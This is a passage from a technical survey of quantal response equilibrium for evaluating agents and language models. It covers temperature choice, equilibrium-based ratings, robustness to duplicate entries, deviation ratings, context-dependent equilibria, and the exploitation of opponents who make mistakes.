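This is good evidence that a player with a noisier table should assume a higher τ. It doesn't provide a formula for τ, because the experiment tuned λ separately for each condition, using the same games it then used to compare the methods. The other methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a player who had to guess the noise level would do worse. The games are also small, and a method that was stable against three rivals might lose to a fourth.

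The logit method also plays a best response to the QRE instead of the QRE's mixed strategy. In a constant-sum game where players need to mix, an opponent can exploit a deterministic choice even if the prediction behind it was exact. In a symmetric meta-game, the best response to a QRE is the agent with the largest share, so the experiment supports using QRE to pick a winner. It doesn't show whether the other agents' shares or order are meaningful.

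### Larger games with missing actions

In *Selecting Robust Strategies Based on Abstracted Game Models*, Veliz and Kiekintveld (2017) extended the experiment to games with 20 actions per player. Before a method analysed a game, they shrank it to as few as five actions per player instead of adding noise. They shrank the games either by keeping the actions that did best against uniform play, much as an evaluator might leave weak agents out of a table, or by grouping similar actions and averaging their payoffs. More than 30 methods and settings competed in 24 tournaments of 500 games each.

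These results support QRE less clearly than the earlier results did. No method was best throughout. QRE and the best response to uniform play were the most robust to the errors across conditions, and QRE was the more consistent of the two. Nash equilibrium did well in zero-sum games but not in the other classes of games.

The best λ also depended on the class of game. In zero-sum games, predictions closer to equilibrium worked better. In the other classes, λ = 0.05 did very well, and Veliz and Kiekintveld describe this setting as the closest to uniform play. The value looks small because most of their payoffs ran from −100 to 100. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it corresponds to λ = 10, well past the crossover in the three-agent table. *Selecting Robust Strategies when Players do not Know Exactly What Game They are Playing* (Veliz, 2021) later developed a new family of methods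 designed to withstand such errors.

### Estimating τ from real choices

If the meta-game is meant to predict which agents people will use, τ should come from data on people's choices. The evaluator needs to know how many players chose each agent, and can then fit λ the same way as for moves in a base game.

Suppose that 25% of players choose A, 65% choose B and 10% choose C. Against that mixture, A wins 48% of its games, B wins 53% and C wins 35.5%. B is 2.6 times as popular as A with a payoff advantage of 0.05, which implies λ = 19. A is 2.5 times as popular as C with an advantage of 0.125, which implies λ = 7.3. The maximum-likelihood estimate, 11.7, lies between the two and doesn't reproduce the shares exactly.

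A mismatch like this may mean that players care about something other than winning. C might be cheaper, or already installed. An evaluator can add the price to the payoffs, or represent habit with a reference policy, but each addition needs its own data. The number of independent choices may also be small, since a company that picks one agent and uses it in a million matches has made only one choice.

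Borrowing λ from laboratory experiments doesn't solve the problem. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) gives 1.05 as the best-fitting λ for people in a set of two-player, two-action games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura ran. That figure is per unit of payoff in their experiment. If applied to win rates, it would make an agent that always wins only 2.9 times as likely to be chosen as one that always loses, and it would put A first in the three-agent table. People choosing a move in an experiment may also be much less careful than a company choosing a product.

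### Lowering τ to zero

Letting τ fall to zero removes the need to estimate it. The result is the limiting logit equilibrium, which shows what to choose when the other players make no mistakes. Liu and colleagues use this equilibrium for their ratings partly because it is unique.

Another argument for a low τ is that players learn from experience. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes a common interpretation of QRE in which λ measures how accurately players with limited experience judge their options. If play settles down and players keep learning, their judgements should improve, λ should rise and their choices should approach a Nash equilibrium. But in a market where developers release new agents every few weeks, players may never gain enough experience with one set of agents for this to happen.

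The drawback of a high λ is that small payoff differences have large effects. At λ = 100, an error of 0.01 in an expected payoff changes the odds between two agents by a factor of 2.7, even before the other players respond. At λ = 2.77, the factor is only 1.03. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) describes a perturbed best response, the kind of noisy choice that QRE uses, as a more stable approximation to Nash equilibrium, but one that changes when someone adds a redundant agent.

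Whether the instability affects the ranking depends on the table. In the three-agent example, the end of the path is one of the more reliable points for comparing A and B. B ranks above A there whenever it wins more than half of their games, which happens in about 97% of samples of 100 games. The order is much less certain near the crossover.

### Reporting the whole path

A path-following solver computes the equilibria at higher temperatures on its way to τ = 0, so reporting them takes little extra work. For the three-agent table, it would be enough to report that A leads above τ = 0.36, B leads below it, and C overtakes A for second place at τ = 0.026. Intervals from resampled games would show how firmly the data support each change.

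The path makes the assumption about τ visible, so readers who know more about the players can apply their own. The other approaches help show which parts of the path are plausible. If matching τ to the players' errors gives λ = 26, and estimating λ from their observed choices gives about 12, B ranks first at both values, so the choice between them doesn't affect the winner.

With 21 agents, 210 pairs could change places, so a full list of crossovers would be hard to use. An evaluator can report the changes in first place and show the rest in a chart. Someone who has to pick one agent still needs to make an assumption about the opponents, and it may be easier to estimate which agents they will use than to estimate τ. In the three-agent table, the pick depends on whether more than a fifth of the opponents will use C. If one agent leads along the entire path, and does so in nearly all the resampled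 tables, the evaluator can name it the winner without choosing a temperature.

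## Turning the equilibrium into ratings, and the problem of duplicates

An equilibrium is a list of probabilities, but most people who read an evaluation want one score per agent. An evaluator can take any of three scores from it:

- the agent's share, which is the probability that a player chooses it in equilibrium;
- its payoff, which is the average result of choosing it while the other players keep to the equilibrium;
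- its gain, which is its payoff minus what a player earns on average in the equilibrium.

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, proposed the payoff as a general rating for games with any number of players. For the three-agent table, the scores are:

| | Share, λ = 10 | Payoff, λ = 10 | Gain, λ = 10 | Share, τ → 0 | Payoff, τ → 0 | Gain, τ → 0 |
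|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.321 | 0.473 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| **B** | 0.605 | 0.536 | 0.036 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **C** | 0.074 | 0.325 | −0.175 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

In a logit QRE with a single λ, an agent's share is proportional to exp(λ × payoff), so a higher payoff always means a higher share. The gain subtracts the same number from every payoff, so all three scores rank agents competing for the same seat in the same order. A buyer's score and a seller's score aren't comparable. The gaps between shares can look very different from the gaps between payoffs, though. At λ = 10, B's payoff is only 0.063 above A's, but its share is nearly twice as large.

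As τ falls to zero, either score, share or payoff, may separate agents that the other ties. The two scores never rank a pair of agents in opposite orders, because every agent with a positive share in a Nash equilibrium has the highest available payoff. A and C both end with no share, but C has the higher payoff because it loses to B less often. In the cycle of X, Y and Z, the shares are 29%, 57% and 14%, but every agent has a payoff of 0.5. Marris and colleagues call this equality of payoffs within a cycle the grouping property and count it as an advantage, since no agent in a cycle is simply better than the others.

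Shares are a poor measure of strength in such a cycle because they only have to keep the opponent indifferent. If Z beat X in 95% of games instead of 90%, Y's share would rise from 57% to 60%, even though none of Y's own results had changed.

### Entering C twice

Suppose C's developer releases it under two names, and the evaluator enters both. The second entry is a clone, meaning it has exactly the same payoffs as the first.

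A still leads B whenever C's total share is above 0.2, because a copy of C plays just as C does. At the crossover, A and B have shares of 0.4 each, and each of the two copies of C has 0.1. A is therefore four times as likely to be played as either copy, whereas it was twice as likely as the single C. A's payoff is still 0.25 above C's, so the softmax formula gives exp(0.25λ) = 4, and the crossover moves from λ = 2.77 to λ = 4 ln 4, or about 5.55. With k copies of C it is at 4 ln(2k), which is 12.0 for ten copies and 21.2 for a hundred.

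Between the old crossover and the new one, the second copy changes the winner. At λ = 4 the shares are:

| | A | B | C in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for C | 0.403 | 0.437 | 0.160 |
| Two entries for C | 0.392 | 0.348 | 0.260 |

A overtakes B, even though the evaluation includes no new ability. Rating the agents by payoff or gain doesn't prevent this, because the payoffs depend on the opponents' shares. A's payoff minus B's rises from −0.020 to 0.030.

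Copies of the other agents have the opposite effect. A second entry for B lowers the crossover to 1.57, and a second entry for A lowers it to 0.91. Adding copies of A reduces the share of the field held by C, the only agent that A beats. A developer who wants A to finish first should therefore enter another copy of C.

### The uniform starting point

Softmax has a separate term for every entry, so k copies of C have a total share proportional to k exp(λU), which equals exp(λ(U + τ ln k)). Having k copies therefore has the same effect as adding τ ln k to C's payoff. For two copies at λ = 4, this adds 0.17, as if C won 17 percentage points more of its games.

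Both derivations of the softmax formula explain this addition. In the private-noise version, each entry gets an independent shock, so a player has two chances to overrate C. In the entropy version, splitting probability between two identical entries counts as extra randomness, which earns a bonus. At λ = 0 only entropy matters, and Shannon entropy (the ordinary kind, used so far) is highest when every entry is equally likely, so the path starts with half the probability on the two copies of C when it should start with a third.

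The effect of duplicates is an error if the evaluator wants to know which agent is better. But if τ describes customers who pick carelessly from a list, the effect may be accurate, because a product that appears twice could attract more of them.

The addition τ ln k vanishes as τ falls to zero, and in the three-agent table the path ends with both players choosing B however many copies of C there are. But in a game with several Nash equilibria, copies can determine which one the path reaches. In a version of the conventions game, two players who choose the first agent earn 1.2 each, two who choose the second earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earn nothing. Against uniform play, the first agent earns 0.6 and the second 0.5, so the path leads to both players choosing the first. If the second agent is entered twice, the first agent earns 0.4 against uniform play over the three entries, and each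 copy of the second earns 0.67. The path then leads to both players choosing the second agent and earning 1 each instead of 1.2.

Other selection rules based on Shannon entropy have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of chicken in which both players get 0 if both swerve and −12 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. The Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy is the one where each player swerves with probability 11/12. If "straight" appears twice in each player's list, that equilibrium has a total entropy of at most 0.689. The equilibria in which one player swerves and the other goes straight reach 0.693, because the player who goes straight can choose evenly between the two identical entries. The rule therefore switches to one of these equilibria, and "swerve" and "straight" no longer have equal ratings.

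### Rating language models in a three-player game

Duplicates are a practical problem for public leaderboards of language models, where users may submit the same prompt many times. Many leaderboards use Elo, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the odds of winning. A 400-point lead, for example, means odds of ten to one. Elo ratings reflect average performance, so a kind of prompt that appears often counts for more.

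Liu and colleagues simulated how this could affect the development of new models. Each simulated model had a level of competence in each of several skills, each prompt tested a mixture of skills, and each new model had to be rated above all earlier ones. With Elo, successive models specialised in the skills that the initial prompts happened to test most. Adding the prompts that best separated the models increased this specialisation. With equilibrium ratings, the models improved in one skill after another.

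For real models, Liu and colleagues set up a meta-game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, and two others, the king and the rebel, each choose a model to answer it. The payoffs are as follows:

- The king gets between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers the king's answer to the rebel's.
- The rebel gets the negative of the king's payoff, or −1 if both chose the same model.
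- The prompt player gets the absolute value of the king's payoff, so it earns most from prompts that separate the two models.

Without the −1, the king and the rebel could settle on the same model. Every prompt would then give the prompt player a payoff of zero, so it would have no reason to prefer one prompt over another. A model's rating is its gain when the king plays it.

The data consisted of 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and the answers of 17 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is now out of date. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also one of the 17 models. It compared each pair of answers eight times, four times in each order, for a total of about 544,000 judgements. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first, but language models may favour their own answers, and Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the ranking as an objective assessment.

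### Affinity entropy

To keep copies from affecting the ratings, Liu and colleagues replace the uniform starting point with one that treats a group of copies as a single entry. They find this starting point in four steps, by maximising a new measure of randomness called affinity entropy.

First, they measure the distance D between two of a player's entries as the average squared difference between the entries' payoffs when the other players choose uniformly at random. D is zero only for clones.

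Second, they turn each distance D into a similarity K = exp(−D/(2σ)²), where σ sets how close two entries must be to count as similar. K is 1 for clones and close to 0 for clearly different entries.

Third, they rescale each column of the similarity table. In their experiments, they made the squares of each column's entries add up to 1. If there are two copies of C and nothing else resembles them, each copy's column contains 1/√2 in both copies' rows.

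Fourth, they multiply the rescaled table by the list of probabilities, square the results, add them up and subtract the sum from 1. Suppose A has probability a, B has b, and the copies of C have c₁ and c₂. The multiplication gives a, b and two entries of (c₁ + c₂)/√2, so the affinity entropy is

1 − a² − b² − (c₁ + c₂)².

The formula includes only the total probability of the two copies of C, so dividing that total between them doesn't change the value. The maximum is 2/3, reached only when A and B each have probability 1/3 and the copies have 1/3 between them. Equal probabilities for all four entries give 5/8.

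The solver uses this maximum as the reference policy ref(a), then lowers τ from 1 towards 0.01. The copies of C together start with a third of the probability. The softmax formula multiplies each copy's probability by the same factor, so at every temperature their combined share equals that of a single C. In the three-agent table, the crossover returns to λ = 2.77 however many copies there are.

Each copy still gets only part of the combined share, so an evaluator who ranks entries by share would underrate an agent with many copies. Ranking by payoff or gain avoids this problem. In the experiment below, duplicated prompts had the same ratings as their originals but noticeably smaller shares.

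### The test with redundant prompts

Liu and colleagues then tried to push Gemini 1.5 Pro down the ranking by adding up to 500 copies of existing prompts. They sampled these from the original 500, favouring prompts on which the model did badly against a randomly chosen rebel. Redundant prompts made up a third of the set after 250 copies and half after 500.

Before the attack, the equilibrium ranking differed from Elo's by only a place or two for a few models. After the attack had added 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro was well down the Elo ranking. It stayed first in the equilibrium ranking throughout, and the other models kept their places there too. A possible bias in the judge doesn't weaken this result, because both methods used the same judgements.

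When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Shannon entropy, adding copies changed the equilibrium rankings. The Shannon version also selects a single equilibrium, so that alone is not enough to protect a ranking from duplicates.

The guarantee covers only exact copies. In a further test that added random noise of up to 0.01 to the payoffs of the copied prompts, the rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 adversarial prompts. It is unclear why they didn't change more sharply. The paper reports a kernel variance of 10⁻⁶, and if this is σ², the similarity between two prompts drops to 37% when their payoffs typically differ by 0.002. With noise of up to 0.01, the similarity between a copy and its original would fall below a thousandth, and nearly every copy would count as a new prompt in the starting point.

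In a table of match results, two copies of an agent that play separate games will have different measured win rates, typically several percentage points apart after 100 games. With a kernel this narrow, affinity entropy would treat them as different agents. An evaluator who knows that two entries are the same program should pool their games. Otherwise the kernel has to be wide enough to cover the sampling error, which risks merging agents that really differ.

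Protection against duplicates also discards information about demand. If thousands of users submit similar prompts because they need help with the same task, the repetition is evidence of what users need, but it does not affect the equilibrium. The prompt player chooses prompts that separate strong models, which may not be the ones that matter most to users.

Elo also remains useful when data are scarce. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared ranking methods by how quickly they approached a known correct order as results came in. Elo was consistently reliable, although Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method based on voting theory, ranked Atari-playing agents significantly better. In their synthetic data, each task's ranking of the agents is a noisy version of one true order, which suits methods like Elo that give each agent a single number.

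### The check for risk dominance

The three-player game has many Nash equilibria, and the best model differs between them. In 80 of them, every player chooses one action with certainty, and the king's choice is Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Flash, depending on the equilibrium. Ranking the models therefore requires a reason for preferring one equilibrium to the others.

Liu and colleagues appeal to risk dominance, which favours the safest equilibrium. To test the equilibrium their solver had selected against this criterion, they searched for 127 further equilibria in which players mix, making the ratings of each as different as possible from those of the rest. All 128 had a regret of at most 0.01. Each player began by believing that the others were equally likely to follow any of the 128, and gradually shifted that belief towards the equilibria with higher payoffs. After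 10,000 rounds, Liu and colleagues calculated each player's average payoff from following a given equilibrium while the others followed theirs. The selected equilibrium had the highest total payoff across the three players, and it left none of them much worse off than the other two.

The result supports the selection, but only among the 128 equilibria compared in this one game. Those 128 did not include the 80 equilibria with definite choices, and the search may have missed others. No theorem guarantees that the solver finds a risk-dominant equilibrium in a game of this kind.

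### Deviation ratings

An evaluator can also avoid selecting an equilibrium. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, start from the coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random draw assigns the agents. For each agent, they calculate the gain from committing to it instead of following the draw. In an equilibrium, no gain is above zero. Their algorithm then repeats three steps:

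1. Find the distribution over profiles that makes the largest gain, across all players and agents, as low as possible.
2. Give that value as a rating to the agents whose gains can't go any lower, and fix their gains from then on.
3. Continue with the remaining agents until all have a rating.

Each round is a linear program, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the table. The gains are unique, even though many distributions may produce them. Adding a clone duplicates an existing condition and lets the distribution split probability between the copies. Neither change affects which gains are possible, so the ratings stay the same. The same argument applies to an added agent that plays a random mixture of existing agents, and its rating is the average of theirs, weighted by the mixture's probabilities.

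For the three-agent table, the ratings are −0.10 for A, 0 for B and −0.05 for C, the same as the gains in the Nash equilibrium. These ratings stay the same however many copies are added. The two methods always agree in this way in two-player zero-sum games.

In other games, deviation ratings often produce ties. In the conventions game with payoffs of 1.2 and 1, the first step assigns both players the first agent 45% of the time and the second agent 55% of the time. A player who ignores the draw and always uses the same agent loses 0.545 on average, whichever agent it is. The two agents therefore get the same rating, although both players would be better off if they both used the first.

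The same thing happened when Marris and colleagues rated language models on the 18 tasks of LiveBench, using data from August 2024. They built a three-player game similar to Liu and colleagues', with tasks in place of prompts and differences in task scores in place of a judge. Elo separated the models, but by deviation rating GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place. Each was particularly good at a different task. Marris and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to rank models with different specialities without saying which speciality matters, but someone who has to buy one model still has to choose between the four.

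The ratings can be informative below the top of the list. In a comparison of 20 entries on Atari games, human players were 18th by average score but 7th by deviation rating in the three-player version. Humans do comparatively well on some of the games that are hard for most programs, and those games count for more when the task player looks for differences between strong agents.

Marris and colleagues also tested whether the ratings help improve agents. They kept a population of eight randomly generated strategies per player, and in each round replaced the worst-rated quarter with new random ones. In a three-player poker game, selecting by either average scores or deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium in the full game, but only deviation ratings did so in a negotiation game, where the players' interests are not strictly opposed.

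Someone who switches from QRE to deviation ratings mainly loses the model of how players choose. Deviation ratings have no λ, so they can't show how the ranking changes when opponents choose carelessly. They also assume that the players' moves come from a shared draw instead of independent choices. The linear programs need the whole payoff table, while a sampling solver such as ADIDAS needs only part of it.

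### Equilibria that depend on the prompt

All the methods so far produce a single set of ratings for all uses. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt or a group of users. Its method, NashEval, treats each context as a two-player zero-sum game in which each player chooses an agent. The first player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's agent in that context minus the share who prefer the second player's. The agents with positive probability in equilibrium are the winners for that context, and NashEval doesn't rank them.

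Most contexts have very little data. Someone who votes on a prompt usually sees only two or three agents, and some pairs appear much more often than others. NashEval first predicts the preference for every pair of agents in every context. It then corrects these predictions using their errors on the actual votes, giving more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to be shown. After this correction, small errors in the predictions have only a second-order effect on the payoffs. Finally, NashEval trains a model to predict the equilibrium directly from the context, so it doesn't have to solve a new game each time.

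Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten language models and 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, with preferences from three automatic judges. They measured the margin by which the best opposing choice would beat the predicted equilibrium, on a scale where unanimous preference counts as 1. The margin was 0.380 for NashEval, 0.395 for the best competing method and 0.423 for a single equilibrium across all prompts. The improvement is modest, and 0.380 is still far from equilibrium. NashEval did better with five driving programs under 256 sets of goals, where the corresponding margins were 0.066, 0.099 and 0.105.

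The winners vary with the context. GPT-5 beat every other model on the pooled results for a set of coding tasks, but it wasn't among the winners for some individual tasks. Using votes from the public leaderboard LM Arena, NashEval gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro for English prompts without code, mathematics or detailed instructions, and to DeepSeek R1 for English coding prompts. The true equilibria for LM Arena are unknown, so these results illustrate the method but don't test its accuracy.

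NashEval also gives up some protection against clones in return for stability. In a two-player zero-sum game without any entropy bonus or penalty, the equilibrium probabilities of unrelated agents don't change when someone adds a copy. But if people prefer one of two agents by a tiny margin, that agent gets all the probability, and a tiny error in the data can transfer it all to the other. NashEval avoids such jumps by subtracting a penalty from each player's payoff, in most experiments 0.005 times the sum of the squared probabilities. (With an entropy bonus in its place, the result would be a logit QRE.)

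The penalty works much like a small temperature. If the first agent leads by 0.005, it gets 75% of the probability, and it gets all of it only if it leads by at least 0.01. But dividing probability between two copies reduces the sum of squares, so the penalty favors copies, as Shannon entropy does. If the second agent enters twice, the first agent's probability falls from 75% to 67%, and in an exact tie it falls from 50% to 33%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of this kind doesn't generally preserve guarantees such as independence from clones. In this two-agent case, copies change the first agent's probability only when the margin is below 0.01, and the set of winners stays the same. A logit QRE at a moderate temperature has no such limit, so an evaluator who reports one should merge known duplicates first or give each group of copies the reference probability of a single agent.

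## Scoring an agent against opponents that make mistakes

A QRE shows which strategies are consistent with each other when every player makes mistakes. An evaluator may instead want to know which strategy earns the most against opponents that make mistakes, and this may not be the QRE strategy. In the QRE of the matching-pennies game at λ = 1, Row plays Up with probability 0.894 and Column plays Left with probability 0.313. If Column keeps to that strategy, Row earns 2.59 with its QRE mixture and 1.75 with its Nash mixture, but about 2.82 by always playing Up. The QRE mixture earns less than always playing Up because it sometimes plays Down, a mistake that some agents can avoid.

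Always playing Up is risky, though, because Row gets nothing if Column notices and switches to Right. Row's safest strategy is to play Up one time in ten, which earns 0.9 whatever Column does.

### Quantal Nash and quantal Stackelberg equilibrium

Column might also adapt imperfectly, by responding to Row's actual strategy with a softmax. Two solution concepts describe a fully rational player facing such an opponent. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, Row plays a best response to Column's strategy, while Column responds to Row's strategy by softmax. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, Row commits to the strategy that earns the most, given that Column will observe it and respond by softmax.

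At λ = 1, Row always plays Up in the quantal Nash equilibrium. Column then plays Left 27% of the time, so Row's expected payoff is 2.42 from Up and 0.73 from Down, and Row has no reason to switch. But a best response takes Column's play as given. If Row committed to playing Up less often, Column would play Left more often, and Row would gain from that. Row does best by committing to play Up 72% of the time, which raises Column's frequency of Left to 39% and Row's expected payoff to 2.71.

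| Row's strategy | Probability of Up | Column fixed at Left 0.313 | Column responds with λ = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal Nash | 1 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 0 |
| QRE | 0.894 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 0.11 |
| Quantal Stackelberg | 0.72 | 2.21 | 2.71 | 0.28 |
| Nash | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Safest | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When Column responds to the strategy it faces, the quantal Nash strategy earns less than the ordinary Nash strategy, even though only the quantal one accounts for Column's mistakes. Milec and colleagues proved that this can happen at any λ, even in zero-sum games. In their example, the Nash strategy earns 1.6438 and the quantal Nash strategy earns 1.6366.

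The best commitment can even include a move that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. In another of their games, the leader's first move earns −2 or 8, depending on the opponent's choice, and its second earns −2.2 or −2.5. If the leader always plays the first move, the opponent loses an extra 10 by making a mistake, so at λ = 1 it almost never makes one and the leader earns about −2. If the leader plays the second move 84% of the time, the opponent loses only about 1.3 extra by making a mistake and makes one about one time in five. The leader then earns −1.89 on average.

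### Ties and a wrong λ

Classical Stackelberg analysis assumes that the follower best-responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. Under that assumption, Row would play Up exactly half the time in matching pennies and earn 4.5, because an indifferent Column would pick Left. A quantal Column splits a tie evenly at any λ, so Row earns 2.5. Lowering Up to 0.49 to break the tie doesn't help much, since a Column with λ = 1 still plays Left only 50.5% of the time.

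*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in simulations of network security, where a defender places decoys and an attacker picks a target. The researchers computed defences for six assumed values of λ between 0.5 and 50, and tested each against attackers with six true values. In all 144 combinations, across four versions of the game, the quantal defence beat the classical one, which assumes a perfect attacker, even when the assumed λ was wrong.

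The size of the advantage varied. In one version it averaged 0.19, about a quarter of 1% of the defender's utility of about −77. In another, the classical analysis predicted a utility of −63 for its own defence, which earned about −80 because the tied targets differed so much in value. The first result is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline gains of 46% to 175%, which came from a separate set of 25 configurations.

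Rahman and colleagues also tested a defence designed for λ = 2 against 18 attackers, most of which did not follow the logit formula with that λ. It did better than the classical defence against 12 attackers, effectively tied with it against two, and did slightly worse against four. Those four either made random choices at a fixed rate and otherwise best-responded, or best-responded to a defender that places decoys at random.

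### Exploiting quantal opponents in large games

Computing a quantal Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in two-player games with one decision each. Milec and colleagues proved that computing a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, even zero-sum ones. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

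The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. In the corresponding game, the leader assigns each number to a group, and the follower picks a group and pays the leader its sum. A quantal follower picks the smaller sum more often, so the leader earns most when the sums are equal. An additional game rewards the leader for uneven probabilities, which stops it from tossing a coin for each number. A fast method for finding the best commitment would therefore also solve the division problem quickly.

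One approach for large games adapts counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard poker method that runs many rounds of regret matching at each decision point. When the opponent responds by softmax in every round, CFR appears to converge to a quantal Nash equilibrium. It did so in more than 20,000 test games, but nobody has proved that it always will. In a new variant, restricted quantal response, the opponent responds by softmax with some probability and by best response otherwise. The algorithm adjusts this probability to raise the player's payoff against the softmax opponent.

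The tests covered random one-shot games, random games with several moves, two simplified forms of poker, and Goofspiel 7, a bidding card game with almost 100 million possible histories. On average, the restricted method earned more against quantal opponents than both quantal Nash and Nash strategies. It was also less exploitable than quantal Nash. (Exploitability is the amount a perfect opponent can win beyond what it would get in equilibrium.) The results for Goofspiel are:

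| Strategy | Gain against a quantal opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, by ordinary CFR | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Quantal Nash, by CFR | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Restricted quantal response | 2.412 | 3.849 |

The restricted strategy gains 1.22 more than the Nash strategy against a quantal opponent and loses 3.73 more against a perfect one. Against a mix of the two, the restricted strategy does better on average only when more than 75% of opponents are quantal.

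The averages for the random games with several moves leave out every game in which the Nash strategy was also the best commitment that the researchers' small-game method could find. The researchers discarded those games before running the tests. To keep 300 games, they had to generate 3,571 of the smallest size but only 317 of the largest. In more than nine out of ten of the smallest games, then, it made no difference whether the player modelled the opponent's mistakes.

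### Limiting the risk

The safest way to exploit mistakes is to limit how much a perfect opponent could win in return. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) studied this in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. They used 24 opponents that depart from equilibrium in fixed ways. Some make one or two blunders, and others make small errors at every decision.

Fully exploiting a weak opponent can expose an agent to large losses, especially when the opponent's mistakes are small. In one comparison, the most exploitable strategy was the best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium, and a perfect opponent could win 3.01 chips a hand from it. Many moves earn almost the same amount against a near-equilibrium opponent, so tiny differences push the best response to extremes. Against an opponent that called too often, a more moderate response collected 46%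 of the available gain with 6% of the exploitability of a full best response.

Li and Huang built an agent that estimates how its opponent departs from equilibrium and computes a moderate response. It then calculates the response's exploitability, which is the exact amount a perfect opponent could win from it, and uses the response only if that amount is at most 0.15 chips a hand. This agent gained 0.209 chips a hand. Another agent used the same estimates but played a full best response on half its hands. It gained only slightly more, 0.227, and was still badly exposed, with an exploitability of 2.04. Exploitability can be calculated exactly only in games small enough for a computer to search completely.

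The cautious agent was slow to detect small errors. After 800 hands it had begun to exploit only one of the 12 opponents that erred slightly at every decision, and after 5,000 it had begun to exploit seven. Quantal mistakes are of this kind, since a softmax player departs slightly from best play at every decision.

### Albatross

An agent can learn faster if it assumes that its opponents' mistakes follow the logit formula, because it then only has to estimate λ. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) presents such an agent, Albatross. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, to games where everyone moves at once. The paper calls its parameter a temperature, but it works as a precision, with 0 for random play and 10 for nearly optimal play.

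Training has two stages. In the first, a network learns to play the QRE at any λ in this range. Each practice game uses a randomly drawn λ, which the network receives as an input. The program searches a few moves ahead, solves for the QRE among the resulting positions, and trains the network on the solution. In the second stage, another network learns to respond to the first and receives each opponent's λ as an input.

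During a real game, Albatross estimates each opponent's λ by maximum likelihood from the moves so far and passes it to the second network. The estimate settles within 20 to 30 moves, so the method doesn't suit very short games.

Like the fixed Column in the table above, the opponents in this model play their part of a QRE and don't respond to Albatross's actual strategy. Mahlau and colleagues argue that quantal Stackelberg equilibrium suits repeated play, where opponents can learn what a player does, but not a first meeting between strangers.

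In Overcooked, a cooperative game where two cooks share a kitchen, Albatross played with a partner program trained to imitate people. It scored 37.6% more on average than PECAN, the best previous method, and beat every competing method in four of the five kitchens. It also worked with partners that followed a fixed script, such as putting onions everywhere, although such partners don't make quantal mistakes. It scored higher than a method designed for biased partners in five of six tests, but some of the differences were well within the error. Small errors in estimating the partner's λ had little effect on the score, but large overestimates lowered it considerably.

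The competitive test was Battlesnake, a game in which snakes on a grid try to outlive each other. Albatross beat tree-search opponents more often than an AlphaZero agent with the same training time did. Its advantage was generally largest against weak opponents and disappeared against strong ones. None of these opponents had trained specifically to beat Albatross, so the results show how well it exploits mistakes but not how exploitable it is.

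### Risk-averse quantal response

Later work adds caution to quantal response. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, players still choose better actions more often, but they judge each action pessimistically. One version replaces the expected payoff of an action with

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θu)],

where u is the action's payoff, E is the average over the opponents' choices, and θ measures risk aversion. As θ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary expected payoff, and as θ grows it approaches the worst possible payoff. Suppose hunting a stag earns 4 if a partner joins in and 0 otherwise, while hunting a hare always earns 2. If the partner joins 70% of the time, the stag is worth 2.8 on average. At θ = 1 its risk-averse value is only 1.16, so the player prefers the hare.

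Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained agents on a version of the stag hunt and on Overcooked. In the stag hunt, the less risk-averse pairs hunted stags and earned about 60 per episode, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hares and earned about 20. The most risk-averse agents' scores hardly changed when their partners behaved erratically. But the paper measures robustness relative to each agent's normal score, and the less risk-averse agents would have to lose about two thirds of theirs to score as low as the most risk-averse agents.

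The Overcooked results are stronger because risk aversion lowered scores only slightly in normal play. When the partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their score, while agents trained with ordinary QRE or Nash equilibrium kept less than 40%. With unfamiliar partners, ordinary QRE did about as well as Nash equilibrium, so Gonzales and colleagues attribute the improvement to risk aversion rather than noise.

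Risk aversion can also make an equilibrium easier to compute. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives conditions on risk aversion and noise under which the equilibrium is unique and a learning algorithm converges to it.

### A test with two curves

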